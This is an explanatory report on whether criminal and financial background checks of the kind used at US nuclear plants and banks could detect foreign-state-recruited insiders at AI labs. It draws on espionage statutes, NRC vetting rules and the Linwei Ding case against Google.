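# Can criminal and financial checks catch state-recruited insiders at AI labs?

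## What is a state-recruited insider, and why might a clean record hide one?

An insider is an employee, contractor or partner who misuses authorised access to an organisation's secrets, systems or premises. Some insiders act for themselves, out of greed or resentment, but a state-recruited insider acts for a foreign government that planted, hired, persuaded or coerced them. Soviet intelligence had such people inside the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. David Feith argued in *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, his testimony to the US House intelligence committee, that the leading AI labs are now prime targets too.

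Nuclear plants, banks and other sensitive employers have long vetted their staff, mainly for past crimes, debts and false credentials. Would the same checks at an AI lab find an employee who works for a foreign state but has none of these on record?

Two features of an insider matter most for whether criminal and financial checks can catch them. Martin and Mercer (2025) call these external influence (how far an outside party directs the person) and timing (whether the person meant harm before joining or came to it later). Their paper, *I'm Sorry Dave*, is about what personnel security can teach people who worry about AI systems. It rates insiders recruited and directed by a capable outside power as the most dangerous.

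### What a lab holds, and who can reach it

The most obvious target is an AI model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the trained model. Whoever copies them can run the model. The research organisation RAND called them an AI developer's "crown jewels" in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. Weights are files, so a lab can keep them on a few servers and limit who logs in. The people who can reach them are mainly those who train the model, do research on it, or run the machines that serve it to staff and customers.

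Training methods are much harder to contain. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND sequel to the report on weights, examines the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. This knowledge is in code, documents, chat messages and researchers' heads. Some of it is so compact that, according to experts at the report's workshop, an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party could leak an idea as important as the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Many people also need this knowledge to do their jobs, including engineers and IT staff as well as the researchers who thought of it.

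Stolen weights give the thief one working system immediately, while a stolen training method can improve every later system the thief builds. Using the method requires computing power, data and engineers, which a lone employee lacks. A state with its own AI industry has these resources, which is one reason to expect states among the buyers.

Labs that build their own hardware can also lose chip and data-centre designs. Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, took company papers describing the machines and software on which Google trains large models. According to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026), some of the chip blueprints were meant to give Google an edge over Amazon and Microsoft and to reduce its reliance on Nvidia. Hardware engineers can reach such material, and so can the programmers who write software for the machines.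 Feith adds that contractors and cloud providers work alongside a lab's own staff, and that lab employees travel, publish and change jobs freely.

### How an insider comes to serve a state

An insider can already be working for a government when the lab hires them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this candidate placement. The state employs and trains its own people, then helps them become strong applicants for sensitive posts. The method is costly but very effective, and an intelligence service may train its agents long before it picks the company they will join. The RAND team considers such operatives hard to detect even at a lab with very strict security.

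Martin and Mercer report that, in known cases, insiders more often turn after joining than infiltrate deliberately. An approach to a serving employee can look like ordinary professional courtesy, as it did at GE Aviation, an American maker of aircraft engines. ITIF's *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats*, a think-tank study of Chinese economic espionage, describes how a Chinese university official invited one of the company's engineers on LinkedIn to give a research talk. The official asked for highly technical content, then introduced the engineer to Yanjun Xu, who claimed to belong to a provincial science association but was an officer of the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. Xu later asked for a directory of the engineer's company files, copied to a hard drive, and arranged to meet him in Europe. Belgian authorities arrested Xu when he arrived.

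State-backed talent programmes, which pay or honour experts for bringing skills and technology to the sponsoring country, also recruit people who already work at a company. General Electric hired the engineer Xiaoqing Zheng in 2008, and China's Thousand Talents Program selected him four years later. In 2022 a jury convicted him of conspiracy to commit economic espionage. Joining a talent programme does not prove that someone is a spy. ITIF, which takes a hard line on China, still calls the movement of talent a legitimate and even beneficial part of innovation.

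A state can coerce someone who has no sympathy for it. The threat may be physical, legal or financial, and in extreme cases the state threatens the target's family. A recruiter can also create the leverage. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe the usual method, in which the recruiter persuades someone to do a small favour that seems harmless, then reveals that it was a serious breach, perhaps a crime, and threatens to report them unless they do more. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 can add to the pressure. It obliges Chinese organisations to assist with intelligence work, so a demand may reach an engineer abroad through a university, a former employer or a business partner in China.

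Some insiders volunteer to help a government, and they become state-recruited once it accepts and starts directing them. Dongfan "Greg" Chung joined the aerospace company Rockwell in 1973. By 1979 he was writing to a contact at a Chinese technical institute, regretting that he had not yet contributed anything to the motherland and offering to help. Chinese aviation bodies accepted and sent him requests over the following years.

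One person can fit two of these descriptions, as an employee who turned at one company and an applicant who already planned to steal from the next. Xiaorong You, a chemist, agreed to pass on trade secrets while she worked for Coca-Cola, in a scheme that was to bring her Thousand Talents money. In 2017 she moved to Eastman Chemical, partly to steal trade secrets there too.

### The engineer who steals for himself

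Many insiders steal files without being recruited. An engineer may copy them to start a company, get a better job, or save a new employer years of development. That engineer is not a state-recruited insider, even if the company is in China and the files are the same ones an intelligence service would have asked for.

It can be hard to tell a state-recruited insider from someone who steals for profit. In 2006 Wei Pang and Hao Zhang, engineers at the American component makers Avago and Skyworks, began planning a factory in China for a type of filter used in wireless devices. Their plan resembled an ordinary business built on stolen designs, but they also linked it to Chinese military strength. Tianjin University, which had state funding, became their partner and advised them on a shell company to disguise where the technology came from. A court convicted Zhang of economic espionage in 2020.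 Even when a thief works only for a private Chinese firm, the firm's duty to assist intelligence work means the secret may not stay there. The damage to the lab could then be the same as if a state had recruited the thief, but a thief without a handler has no contact with a foreign service that could be discovered in advance.

### Two crimes and the element that divides them

American law covers these thefts with two crimes. Trade-secret theft, section 1832 of title 18, is taking a commercially valuable secret for the economic benefit of someone other than its owner, while intending or knowing that the owner will be harmed. It carries up to ten years in prison and does not require any link to a foreign state. Economic espionage, section 1831, carries up to fifteen years and a fine of up to $5 million. The U.S. Code's *Economic espionage* section lists the same acts of stealing, copying and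 receiving, but instead of economic benefit and injury, prosecutors must prove that the thief intended or knew that the offence would benefit a foreign government, instrumentality or agent.

The Ninth Circuit's *Economic Espionage (18 U.S.C. § 1831)*, a model instruction for juries in the western states, gives the statutory definition of a foreign "instrumentality" as any body, including a company, that a foreign government substantially owns, controls, sponsors, commands, manages or dominates. A state-owned manufacturer qualifies, but a private start-up qualifies only if prosecutors can show that it has one of these ties to a foreign government. The thief's intent to benefit a foreign government is a separate question. Prosecutors usually prove it with communications, payments or a documented relationship, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned,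 theft convictions stand*.

Judge Vince Chhabria held in 2025 that economic espionage under section 1831 does not require that a government sponsored the theft or that the secret actually changed hands. Courthouse News' *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets* (2025) reported that he read "benefit" broadly enough to include a reputational, strategic or tactical gain. The Ninth Circuit's own commentary is somewhat at odds with this, since it recommends the jury instruction for cases with evidence of intelligence activity that a foreign government sponsored or coordinated. Even on the broad reading, prosecutors can fail to prove the thief's state of mind. In August 2026 Chhabria threw out Ding's seven economic espionage convictions but left the seven for trade-secret theft in place. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026)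 quotes him as finding only "an intent to make money off the Chinese government".

Neither economic espionage nor trade-secret theft matches the category of state-recruited insider. Someone who steals in the hope of pleasing a government they have had no contact with may be guilty of economic espionage without having been recruited. A recruit whose handler left no trace may be convicted only of trade-secret theft. Counting economic espionage convictions to estimate the number of recruits will therefore include some people who weren't recruited and miss some who were.

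### The argument against relying on records

Record-based vetting means judging a person by documents about their past. An employer, or a screening firm it pays, searches court files for convictions and credit reports for unpaid debts, asks former employers and universities to confirm jobs and degrees, and checks that identity papers match the applicant. A person has a clean history if these checks find no crime, bad debt or false credential at the time. A crime or bad debt appears in the records only if somebody noticed it and wrote it down. A conviction, for instance, requires a crime that came to light, a charge and a guilty verdict.

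Other inquiries use information beyond criminal and financial records. A foreign-influence check covers ties to a foreign state, such as payments, contracts, affiliations and contacts. Counterintelligence, the government work of identifying and stopping foreign intelligence services, draws on informants, intercepted communications and other secret sources.

1. Record-based checks detect only past misconduct that someone recorded. The vetting rules for nuclear plants and banks would bear this out if they direct employers to such records and little else. It would fail if the rules also probe foreign ties, or if records can forecast as well as detect. A large unpaid debt may mark out a person whom a foreign service could buy.

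2. A foreign state can choose recruits who have no such record. The life histories of convicted spies, up to their first contact with a handler, are the natural evidence. If most had clean histories, the premise stands. It weakens if recruiters have little choice: few people can reach a lab's weights, fewer would betray it, and a service may have to accept one with debts or a conviction.

3. Many recruits turn only after the check. Dates would settle this: when the employer hired the person, when the state made contact, when the theft began. Martin and Mercer's finding on timing points the right way, but it covers insiders of every kind, fraudsters and leakers included, and state recruits could differ. Continuous vetting, meaning repeated automated checks of records during employment, would help only if turning leaves a mark such as an arrest or a new debt.

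4. Therefore the checks miss state-recruited insiders. How investigators found the recruits they caught is the direct test. A single recruit whom a criminal or credit check exposed would refute the claim that the checks miss all of them. The claim that they miss most needs numbers, and what an alarm is worth depends also on the base rate, here the share of staff who are state-recruited insiders.

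A state can get past a background check by choosing recruits with clean records or by recruiting people after they have passed it, and evidence against one method doesn't rule out the other. Nearly all the evidence on both comes from people whom investigators caught, which skews it in two ways. The case files leave out applicants whom a check turned away, so the checks look weaker than they are. They also leave out recruits whom nobody has caught, and if a clean history helped to hide those recruits, the checks look stronger than they are.

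## What do nuclear plants and banks check, and what were the checks built to find?

Before a nuclear plant in the United States gives anyone unescorted access, it searches for convictions and bad debts, and a psychologist or psychiatrist must assess the person. Trained colleagues then watch for worrying behaviour for as long as the access lasts. A bank's legal duties are narrower and centre on convictions for dishonesty. Neither industry's rules require an employer to find out whether an applicant has ties to a foreign government.

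The nuclear rule is section 73.56 of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses commercial reactors, published it in 1991 and added requirements after the attacks of 11 September 2001, according to its web summary, *Access Authorization Programs*. The current text, *Personnel access authorization requirements for nuclear power plants* in the government's online edition of the regulations (eCFR), covers anyone who may enter a plant's protected or vital areas unescorted. It also covers people whose jobs let them act electronically, on site or remotely, in ways that could harm the plant's safety, security or emergency preparedness, even if they never enter those areas. The rule is therefore a useful model for an AI lab, whose staff reach model weights over a network.

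A plant must have "high assurance" that these people are trustworthy and reliable. They must not pose an unreasonable risk to public health and safety or to "the common defense and security". Spying could count as a risk to defense and security, but the only example in the rule is radiological sabotage, which means damaging a plant to release radiation.

### Before access

The investigation starts with the applicant's signed consent. The plant can deny access solely because an applicant refuses to sign or lies about their personal history. A recruit who gives a true history can sign without worry. The consent stage matters more when an applicant has hidden a job or an earlier refusal, because the plant can act on the lie without proving the reason for it.

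Applicants must also disclose whatever personal history the plant's own programme requires. The rule sets a minimum, so a plant could add questions about foreign payments, contracts or contacts, but the rule does not require it to.

Next the plant confirms that applicants are who they claim to be. It checks that their social security number is their own, that a foreign national's immigration status is as claimed, and that any fingerprint results fit the identity. A careful identity check is a good defence against state-recruited impostors, such as the North Korean IT workers who have used stolen American identities to get remote jobs at US companies, but it won't expose an engineer who works for a foreign state under their own name.

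The employment check covers the past three years, or the time since the applicant turned 18, if shorter. The plant must question every employer from the most recent year and, for the two years before that, the employer the applicant worked for longest in each month. It must also establish what the applicant did while unemployed, and it confirms enrolment and grades for periods of study. If a former employer or university doesn't reply within three business days, the plant records this and looks for another source.

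This check could well expose an invented job or an unexplained gap. It is weaker against candidate placement, because the applicants a state trains have real jobs and degrees. It also covers only the past three years, so it would miss training that ended four years ago. If the state controls the applicant's last employer, whoever answers the plant's questions has every reason to give a good report. The rule focuses on dismissals, disciplinary trouble and eligibility for rehire, and gives no guidance on how to weigh three years with a clean record at a foreign military institute.

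Plants must also evaluate each applicant's full credit history, including everything that a national credit agency reports and any sign of a misused social security number. A credit report covers only borrowing and repayment, so it would reveal a large debt but not salary from a second employer, money in a foreign account or shares in a foreign company. A recruit who pays off loans with a handler's money may even improve their credit report.

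The credit check has another gap for people who have lived abroad. If an applicant's American credit history doesn't cover at least the last seven years, the plant must document all its attempts to get information from a relevant body in the other country, though those attempts don't have to succeed. The official who decides on access may refuse an applicant if the plant knows too little about them, but the rule doesn't require a refusal. At a lab that hires researchers from around the world, this exception could apply to a large share of the staff, including some whose home governments control the records.

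Nuclear plants ask an applicant's references about the applicant's reputation for trustworthiness and reliability. The references cannot be close relatives or members of the applicant's household. A former colleague might mention that the applicant talked about owing something to another country, but applicants provide their own references, and a recruit would be unlikely to name that colleague.

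Nuclear plants get applicants' criminal records from the FBI. Section 73.57, in eCFR's *Requirements for criminal history records checks of individuals granted unescorted access*, requires a plant to take an applicant's fingerprints and send them through the NRC to the Attorney General. The plant receives the FBI's record through the NRC and must consider all of it. The record shows what law-enforcement agencies have reported to the FBI about a person, mainly arrests and their outcomes. It is separate from the bureau's counterintelligence files, so the check can find no record for an applicant whom the FBI is secretly investigating as a possible spy. Crimes committed abroad are often missing too.

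The fingerprint check has its best chance of exposing a recruit who was previously arrested for stealing trade secrets, because the arrest would show up. Even then, the plant can't deny access solely because of an arrest that ended in acquittal or dropped charges, or one more than a year old with no known outcome. These limits protect innocent people, but they also protect anyone whose case failed for lack of proof. The plant also can't use the record in a way that discriminates by national origin, such as treating the same arrest as more serious because the applicant was born in China.

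Every new applicant also takes a standardised psychological test, which a licensed psychologist or psychiatrist interprets against thresholds set in advance. Anyone whose scores suggest a personality disturbance or mental illness must have a clinical interview, as must everyone in the most critical jobs. The test might identify an angry or unstable person tempted to volunteer for a foreign intelligence service, but someone whom such a service chose for being calm and professional should have little trouble passing. An interviewer might notice a false life story, but the interview is meant to judge mental fitness, and clinicians have no special means of testing loyalty.

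Plants also test staff for drugs and alcohol, before granting access and then at random. The tests find people who may be unfit to work safely. They could also reveal an addiction that a recruiter might exploit, though most recruits need not have one.

### After access

Everyone in the programme has to report behaviour by colleagues that could endanger the plant. They first take a course and pass an examination, then take refresher training about once a year. A reviewing official reassesses anyone who is reported. If the official has reason to doubt the person's trustworthiness, the plant must suspend or end their access while it investigates.

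Behavioral observation by colleagues has the best chance of any nuclear check of catching a recruit with a clean history, because it covers what people are doing now. It can also catch someone who was recruited after being hired. Colleagues might notice that an engineer keeps asking for documents unrelated to their work, or seems to have a second job in another country.

According to the NRC, nuclear plants train people to notice, at a minimum, changes in behaviour "that could indicate degraded or impaired performance". This training is suited to catching drunkenness, exhaustion and mental breakdown. But an insider who was already working for a foreign state when hired may show no change, and copying files at a desk looks much like ordinary work. A lab that borrowed the nuclear method would have to train its staff to look for different things.

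Supervisors also review employees every year and interview any they don't see often enough to form an opinion. Employees must promptly report any arrest, charge, conviction or other legal action that could lead to prison or requires a court appearance, apart from minor matters such as speeding tickets. Recruitment by a foreign intelligence service usually involves none of these. The GE Aviation case began with a LinkedIn invitation, and an engineer at a nuclear plant who received a similar one would not have to report it under this rule. People with government security clearances do have to report many foreign contacts.

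Plants must repeat the criminal and credit checks at least every five years, or every three years for people in particularly sensitive jobs, such as security managers, reactor operators and network administrators. People in these jobs also have a new psychological assessment every five years. If a plant misses a deadline, it must withdraw the person's access until the overdue check or assessment is complete.

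Even a recheck done on schedule can miss an employee who has begun helping a foreign state. Xiaoqing Zheng was selected for the Thousand Talents Program four years into his job at General Electric, but that would not in itself have added an arrest to his criminal record or a debt to his credit report. The interval between checks also matters. Someone who passes one check, agrees to help a foreign state a month later and resigns within two years would leave before the next one.

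### What the 2026 proposal would change

In June 2026 the NRC proposed loosening many of its security rules. The changes carry out part of Executive Order 14300, signed by President Trump in May 2025, which directed the agency to reduce unnecessary burdens on reactor owners. In a press release (NRC, 2026), its chairman, Ho Nieh, said the security rules had for too long "reflected the threats and technologies of the past". Nuclear News' *NRC proposes security regulation changes* (2026) calls the plan an "omnibus" overhaul because of its breadth. Its 253 pages cover subjects from drug tests to spent fuel, and only a few of them deal with staff vetting.

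The NRC (2026) published a proposed rule on 26 June that would lower the general standard from "high assurance" to "reasonable assurance" that staff are trustworthy and reliable. Plants would still have to run the first credit check but would no longer have to repeat it. The agency says that, in its experience, repeat credit checks "add little value", and that updated criminal checks and observation by colleagues are better at revealing new problems.

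This judgement is relevant to whether regular financial checks would catch insiders who turn after they are hired. The NRC has overseen such checks for years and now thinks them hardly worth doing. But its evidence is about trouble among plant workers in general, and it gives no figures on how many problems each method found. An intelligence service might still find debts useful when choosing whom to approach, even if a plant seldom learns anything new about its staff from their debts.

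Criminal rechecks would become less frequent for some people. The interval for sensitive jobs would rise from three years to five, and a plant that joined a government monitoring scheme could wait ten years for both sensitive and ordinary jobs. The NRC's example of such a scheme is the FBI's Rap Back service, a form of continuous vetting that automatically notifies an employer when someone whose fingerprints are on file has new criminal activity on record. Rap Back would report an arrest far sooner than a five-year recheck, but like the check it would partly replace, it would miss a recruit who is never arrested.

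Plants would still have to verify identity and compare it with the fingerprint results, but the regulation would no longer specify checks on social security numbers and immigration status. The NRC would keep some approved methods in its guidance, including the immigration check. The change could make impostors somewhat harder to find if plants chose weaker methods. The agency points out that plants would still report access information to the FBI's Threat Screening Center, which runs the federal terrorist watchlist. The government might then recognise a name that the plant would not. But the watchlist is unlikely to include an engineer whom a foreign intelligence service recruited for their clean history.

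The proposal would also weaken the checks that don't depend on records. A supervisor in regular contact with an employee could skip the annual review. Some plants could also drop psychological assessments and full training in behavioural observation. To qualify, a plant would have to show, without counting on guards, operators or any other active response, that saboteurs had no achievable "target set", roughly a group of equipment whose loss would cause a serious release of radiation. It could then give staff brief guidance on reporting questionable behaviour instead, like the Department of Homeland Security's "If you see something, say something" campaign.

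This exemption makes sense if the danger is a release of radiation, because a plant where insiders can do little physical harm needs less protection against them. But an employee of a very safe reactor could still copy its design. An AI lab's main loss would be information, so the exemption would remove the nuclear regime's most relevant protection for a reason that doesn't apply.

The proposal is not yet final, so plants remain under the existing vetting rule. The public comment period closed on 27 July. In February, the NRC's *Rulemaking Activities Planned* (2026) scheduled the final rule for 23 November 2026. By September the date had slipped to 12 January 2027, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026). The first major reactor rule to become final under the executive order was a separate one on licensing reactor designs,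 gHale reported on 28 October in *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* (2026).

### The threat behind the nuclear rule

The best-known criticism of the proposal has little to do with vetting. The Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), an advocacy group that has long pressed for stronger nuclear security, criticized the plan on the day the NRC announced it. Edwin Lyman, the group's director of nuclear power safety, says in *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) that the aim is "simply to save reactor owners money". UCS objects that plants could dismiss their armed responders and rely on local police, and that security forces would no longer have to prevent some attacks that could release more radiation than the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. But it welcomes stricter protection for certain nuclear fuels that terrorists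 might want for a weapon.

The NRC and its critics disagree about how much protection a plant needs, but both are thinking mainly of people who would attack the plant or steal its fuel. The regulations have the same focus, requiring plants to defend against a "design basis threat", the official description of the attackers their security must be able to defeat. The NRC cited that threat's "focus on threats posed by non-state actors" when it explained why plants could handle some sensitive security information less strictly. Under 10 CFR 50.13, reactor owners are not required to take measures specifically to protect against attacks or sabotage by an enemy of the United States, including a foreign government.

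The NRC did not design nuclear vetting mainly to counter foreign intelligence services. Some of its provisions even steer plants away from questions of allegiance. The suitability criteria for security personnel, which the proposal would reissue, state that they neither authorise nor require a plant to look into anyone's political or religious beliefs. This reasonably protects employees, and membership of a political party would be poor evidence of spying anyway. But it means that a favourable decision at a nuclear plant is a judgement about reliability, and an AI lab should not read it as a finding that the person has no foreign handler.

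The nuclear checks could still catch a state's recruit by accident. If a foreign intelligence service used someone with a conviction, a false name or a drinking problem, the plant would have grounds to keep that person out, even without learning who sent them.

### Banks and securities firms

Banking law is much closer to the popular idea of a background check. Under section 19 of the Federal Deposit Insurance Act, people with a conviction for dishonesty, breach of trust or money laundering need written consent from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) to work at an insured bank. The same rule applies to people who avoided a trial for such an offence by entering a diversion programme. Banks therefore have to make reasonable inquiries into an applicant's criminal past. Section 19 doesn't require them to check applicants' debts or send them to a psychologist, though many banks choose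 to run credit checks.

Congress eased the bar in December 2022 with the Fair Hiring in Banking Act. Most offences now stop counting seven years after they took place, or five years after the person left prison. People who offended at 21 or younger become eligible thirty months after sentencing, and lesser offences such as shoplifting or using a false ID stop counting after one year. The exemptions for older and youthful offences don't cover certain serious financial crimes, including bank fraud and embezzlement by bank staff. For those crimes, the FDIC generally cannot consent until ten years after the conviction.

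The list reflects Congress's worry that someone who has stolen from one bank may steal from another, and that the public insurance fund may have to cover the loss. An engineer convicted of stealing trade secrets would probably fall under the bar too, because the 2022 act counts wrongfully taking another's property as dishonesty. But that conviction could stop mattering after seven years, and an engineer who has never been caught has no conviction to declare.

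Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) Rule 17f-2 requires brokers, dealers, transfer agents and clearing agencies to send their staff's fingerprints to the Attorney General for a criminal-history check. Congress laid the basis for the rule in 1975, in the same provision that dealt with missing, counterfeit and stolen securities. The rule exempts employees who don't sell securities, don't regularly handle securities, money or the original records of them, and don't directly supervise those who do.

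The exemption is sensible for a firm that fears theft from its vault or accounts, but an AI lab would be making a mistake if it copied it. A programmer who writes a firm's trading software but never handles clients' money may fall outside the fingerprint rule, although the software could be among the firm's most valuable assets. A lab would need to base its checks on who can access its weights and training methods.

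Brokers face a fuller inquiry. Their firms must register them with the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry's own regulator, using a questionnaire called Form U4. Applicants list ten years of employment and disclose criminal charges and convictions, regulators' findings against them, customer complaints, bankruptcies and unpaid court judgments. FINRA's Rule 3110 requires the firm to investigate the applicant's character and reputation, and to check the form against public records within thirty days of filing it.

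Two parts of Form U4 come closer to a foreign-influence check than anything in the nuclear rule. The felony questions expressly include convictions in foreign courts, and another question covers any other business the applicant is involved in. A truthful answer about other businesses could reveal a start-up in China or a paid post at a foreign university. FINRA wants this information mainly because an outside business can create conflicts of interest or help a broker cheat clients. The question would be just as useful to a lab, but it depends on the applicant's honesty, and a search of American public records may well miss a company registered abroad.

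### Why the same checks suit some crimes better than others

Screening for past convictions works best when a crime is usually discovered and the people who commit it tend to do it again. Theft from a bank fits fairly well, because an auditor eventually compares the accounts and finds the money missing, and the next bank can see any conviction that follows. But many embezzlers have no earlier conviction, so the check catches only some of them even in banking, the business it was made for.

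Sabotage is too rare for anyone to screen for a history of it. The nuclear rule instead requires plants to look for signs that someone is dishonest, unstable or unfit for work, and to keep watching them, because a person's condition can change quickly and one act could do enormous harm. Checks under section 19 and the SEC's fingerprint rule find only recorded misconduct, but at a nuclear plant, a psychologist's interview or a colleague's report can raise concerns about someone with no record.

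Copying secrets leaves the originals in place, so the theft may never be discovered. When Xiaorong You moved from Coca-Cola to Eastman Chemical, prosecutors had not yet charged her, so a fingerprint check at Eastman could not have exposed her. Colleagues at either company who were trained in what to look for might have noticed something.

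## What does the Google case show?

Linwei Ding spent almost a year copying Google's designs for AI supercomputers into a personal account, while he looked for a job and then for investors in China. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury found him guilty of seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. An FBI official called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Seven months later the trial judge threw out the espionage convictions, because prosecutors had not proved that Ding meant to help the Chinese government when he took the files.

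### From a job search to a start-up

Ding finished college in the Chinese city of Dalian in 2010 and moved to California at 23. The Wire China, a news magazine that covered his trial, describes an ordinary career after that. He earned a master's degree at the University of Southern California, worked for the chip-design companies Marvell and Cadence, and bought a townhouse near San Francisco in 2018. He started at Google on 13 May 2019. He wrote software for data centres where thousands of chips work together to train AI models, so he had legitimate access to most of what he later took.

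In August 2020 Ding began exchanging messages with Julian Li, a recruiter in China. Li introduced Ding to six Chinese companies during 2021 and early 2022, with little success. One of them, Meituan, thought he had too little experience with graphics chips. Then Li found Yuan Ye, the chairman of a data-security start-up called Rongshu, which had recently received investment from the payments company Ant Group. Yuan wanted a chief technology officer, and he and Ding spoke by video in May 2022.

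Ding made his first upload on 21 May. He had copied text and screenshots from Google's internal pages into Apple Notes on his work laptop, then converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded 129 of them to a personal Google account. A Google security manager testified that cutting and pasting removed the information identifying the material as Google's, according to Law360's running summary of the case, *USA v. Ding*. The US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) dates the last upload to 2 May 2023.

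Rongshu offered Ding the job in June 2022, at 100,000 yuan a month (about $14,800) plus a bonus and shares. In August, Yuan asked him to tell Rongshu's software team about Moma, Google's internal website, but Ding preferred to wait until he was back in China. He told Yuan that Google's documents were confidential, but that a person's knowledge was no longer confidential after they left the job. From late October he spent five months in China, where he met investors on Rongshu's behalf. He never told Google about the position.

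The plan to build a supercomputer seems to have come later. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by February 2023 Yuan and Ding were discussing how to buy enough Nvidia chips to train a large language model. In April they pitched the project, by then called Zhisuan, to several large Chinese investment firms. All declined, and Ding left Rongshu later that month.

By 30 May he was presenting himself as Zhisuan's chief executive in an application to MiraclePlus, a Beijing start-up programme. As a reference he named a Google vice president who had never met him, and gave an email address that prosecutors said Ding had created himself. When a MiraclePlus intern wrote to ask for a call, the supposed vice president agreed. Ding downloaded a voice-changing program the next day. MiraclePlus accepted him and later took a seven percent stake in the company. On 24 November 2023 Ding presented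 Zhisuan to investors in Beijing, and a few days later he sent his colleagues a document about Google's computing platform that included the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

### How Google found out

Google discovered Ding's activities in two stages. On 2 December 2023, while in China, he uploaded files (66, according to The Wire China) from Google's network to a second personal account, and this time the security team noticed. Some of the files contained information about Google employees, so the team suspected he was about to change jobs and recruit colleagues.

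A senior investigator, Bradley Fuller, questioned Ding by video on 8 December. It was one in the morning in Beijing, and Fuller thought Ding was not in the office. Ding denied having another job or looking for one, and said he had kept the files as evidence of his work. He signed a statement that he had deleted everything and no longer had access to it, and Fuller closed the case. Later that month Ding downloaded the files he had stolen in 2022 and 2023 to his own computer. He also booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January and resigned on 26 December.

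Three days after Ding resigned, Google received a tip about his presentation in Beijing. The company cut off his access, searched the log of his network activity and found the uploads going back to May 2022. Security cameras had also recorded another employee scanning Ding's badge at the office on three days in December when Ding was in China. The employee told Google that Ding had asked for this. FBI agents searched Ding's house on 6 January, the day before his flight.

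Google detected the theft of the 66 files in December but not the much larger set of uploads, so The Next Web is only partly right to credit the company with detecting the theft. Google's systems had logged the larger set as it was uploaded, but nobody recognised it as theft until an outsider's tip gave investigators a reason to look.

### How much he took

Reports of the case give very different figures for the stolen material, mostly because they count different things. The US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) alleged more than 500 files, and a second indictment eleven months later alleged more than 1,000. By the trial, the total had reached 1,255 documents. Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies* reports that the case focused on 105 of these, the ones prosecutors said contained trade secrets.

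| Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| More than 500 files | Confidential files in Ding's first personal account, as of March 2024 | US Department of Justice |
| More than 1,000 files | Confidential files in the same account, as of February 2025 | US Department of Justice |
| 1,255 documents, about 14,000 pages | All the uploads from spring 2022 to spring 2023 | Courthouse News |
| 105 documents | The uploads that prosecutors said held trade secrets | Courthouse News |
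| 2,425 pages, or "more than two thousand" | The pages that prosecutors said held trade secrets | The Wire China |
| 66 files | The separate upload of December 2023 | The Wire China |

The 2,425 pages are probably the combined length of the 105 documents. The dates are harder to reconcile. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* reports that prosecutors told the jury Ding copied documents over eighteen months ending in April 2023. That would put the start in autumn 2021, before he had heard of Rongshu, but the uploads began in May 2022. He may have been copying material into his Notes application for months before he moved anything out of the company. The Wire China reports that he took copious notes from his first day.

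### The charges and the verdict

The first indictment, in March 2024, charged Ding with four counts of trade-secret theft. The second charged him with one count of theft and one of economic espionage for each of seven categories of material, which covered Google's own AI chips, its systems built on graphics chips, its networking hardware and the software for each. Judge Vince Chhabria let the espionage charges go to trial in 2025, but Law360 reported that he already found it "dubious" that Ding was trying to benefit China as opposed to himself.

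At the eleven-day trial, Ding's lawyers described him as an employee who was planning to leave and kept notes to remember his own work. Prosecutors had no evidence that he had sent the files to anyone, or even opened them after uploading them. A defence expert told the jury that the documents had little value to competitors, who could not use them to rebuild Google's technology. The prosecution's experts disputed that view of the documents' value, and the jury convicted Ding on all fourteen counts on 29 January 2026.

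Ding was convicted without proof that he had delivered the files, since neither crime requires delivery. His lawyers also sought to overturn the verdict, arguing that prosecutors had improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent, but Chhabria rejected that claim in June. On 29 June he upheld the theft convictions, citing "overwhelming evidence" that Ding had meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan when he uploaded the files, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026).

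### Why the espionage convictions fell

The espionage counts depended on Ding's state of mind towards the Chinese government at the time of the theft. All seven counts covered June 2022 to 17 April 2023, but nearly all the evidence about the government came from autumn 2023.

There was substantial evidence that Ding sought support and customers from the Chinese state. In early November 2023 he wrote to the head of MiraclePlus that Lingang Group, a state-owned company in Shanghai, would invest 10 million yuan in Zhisuan if MiraclePlus took part. The next day he met officials of a government-backed industrial zone in Chongqing. His presentation to investors listed state bodies as prospective customers, including the supercomputer maker Sugon and a think tank of China's industry ministry. In December he applied to a talent programme in Shanghai and wrote that his product would help China match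 international levels of computing power. An internal Zhisuan memo that month set out plans to sell to government agencies and universities.

Prosecutors offered two ways to connect this evidence with the earlier uploads. One was to infer Ding's intent at the time of the uploads from what he did later. Casey Boome, for the government, argued that a jury could reasonably find Ding had planned to work with state bodies as early as May 2022. In May 2026, Chhabria called this "too great a leap". At a second hearing in June, he said it was very hard to conclude that Ding "had that intent in April based on what he did in September or October", according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*.

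The history of the business supports the judge. When Ding began uploading files, he was talking to a data-security company about a job. The supercomputer he later hoped to sell to state customers was not yet part of the plan, so that sale could hardly have been his reason for stealing the files.

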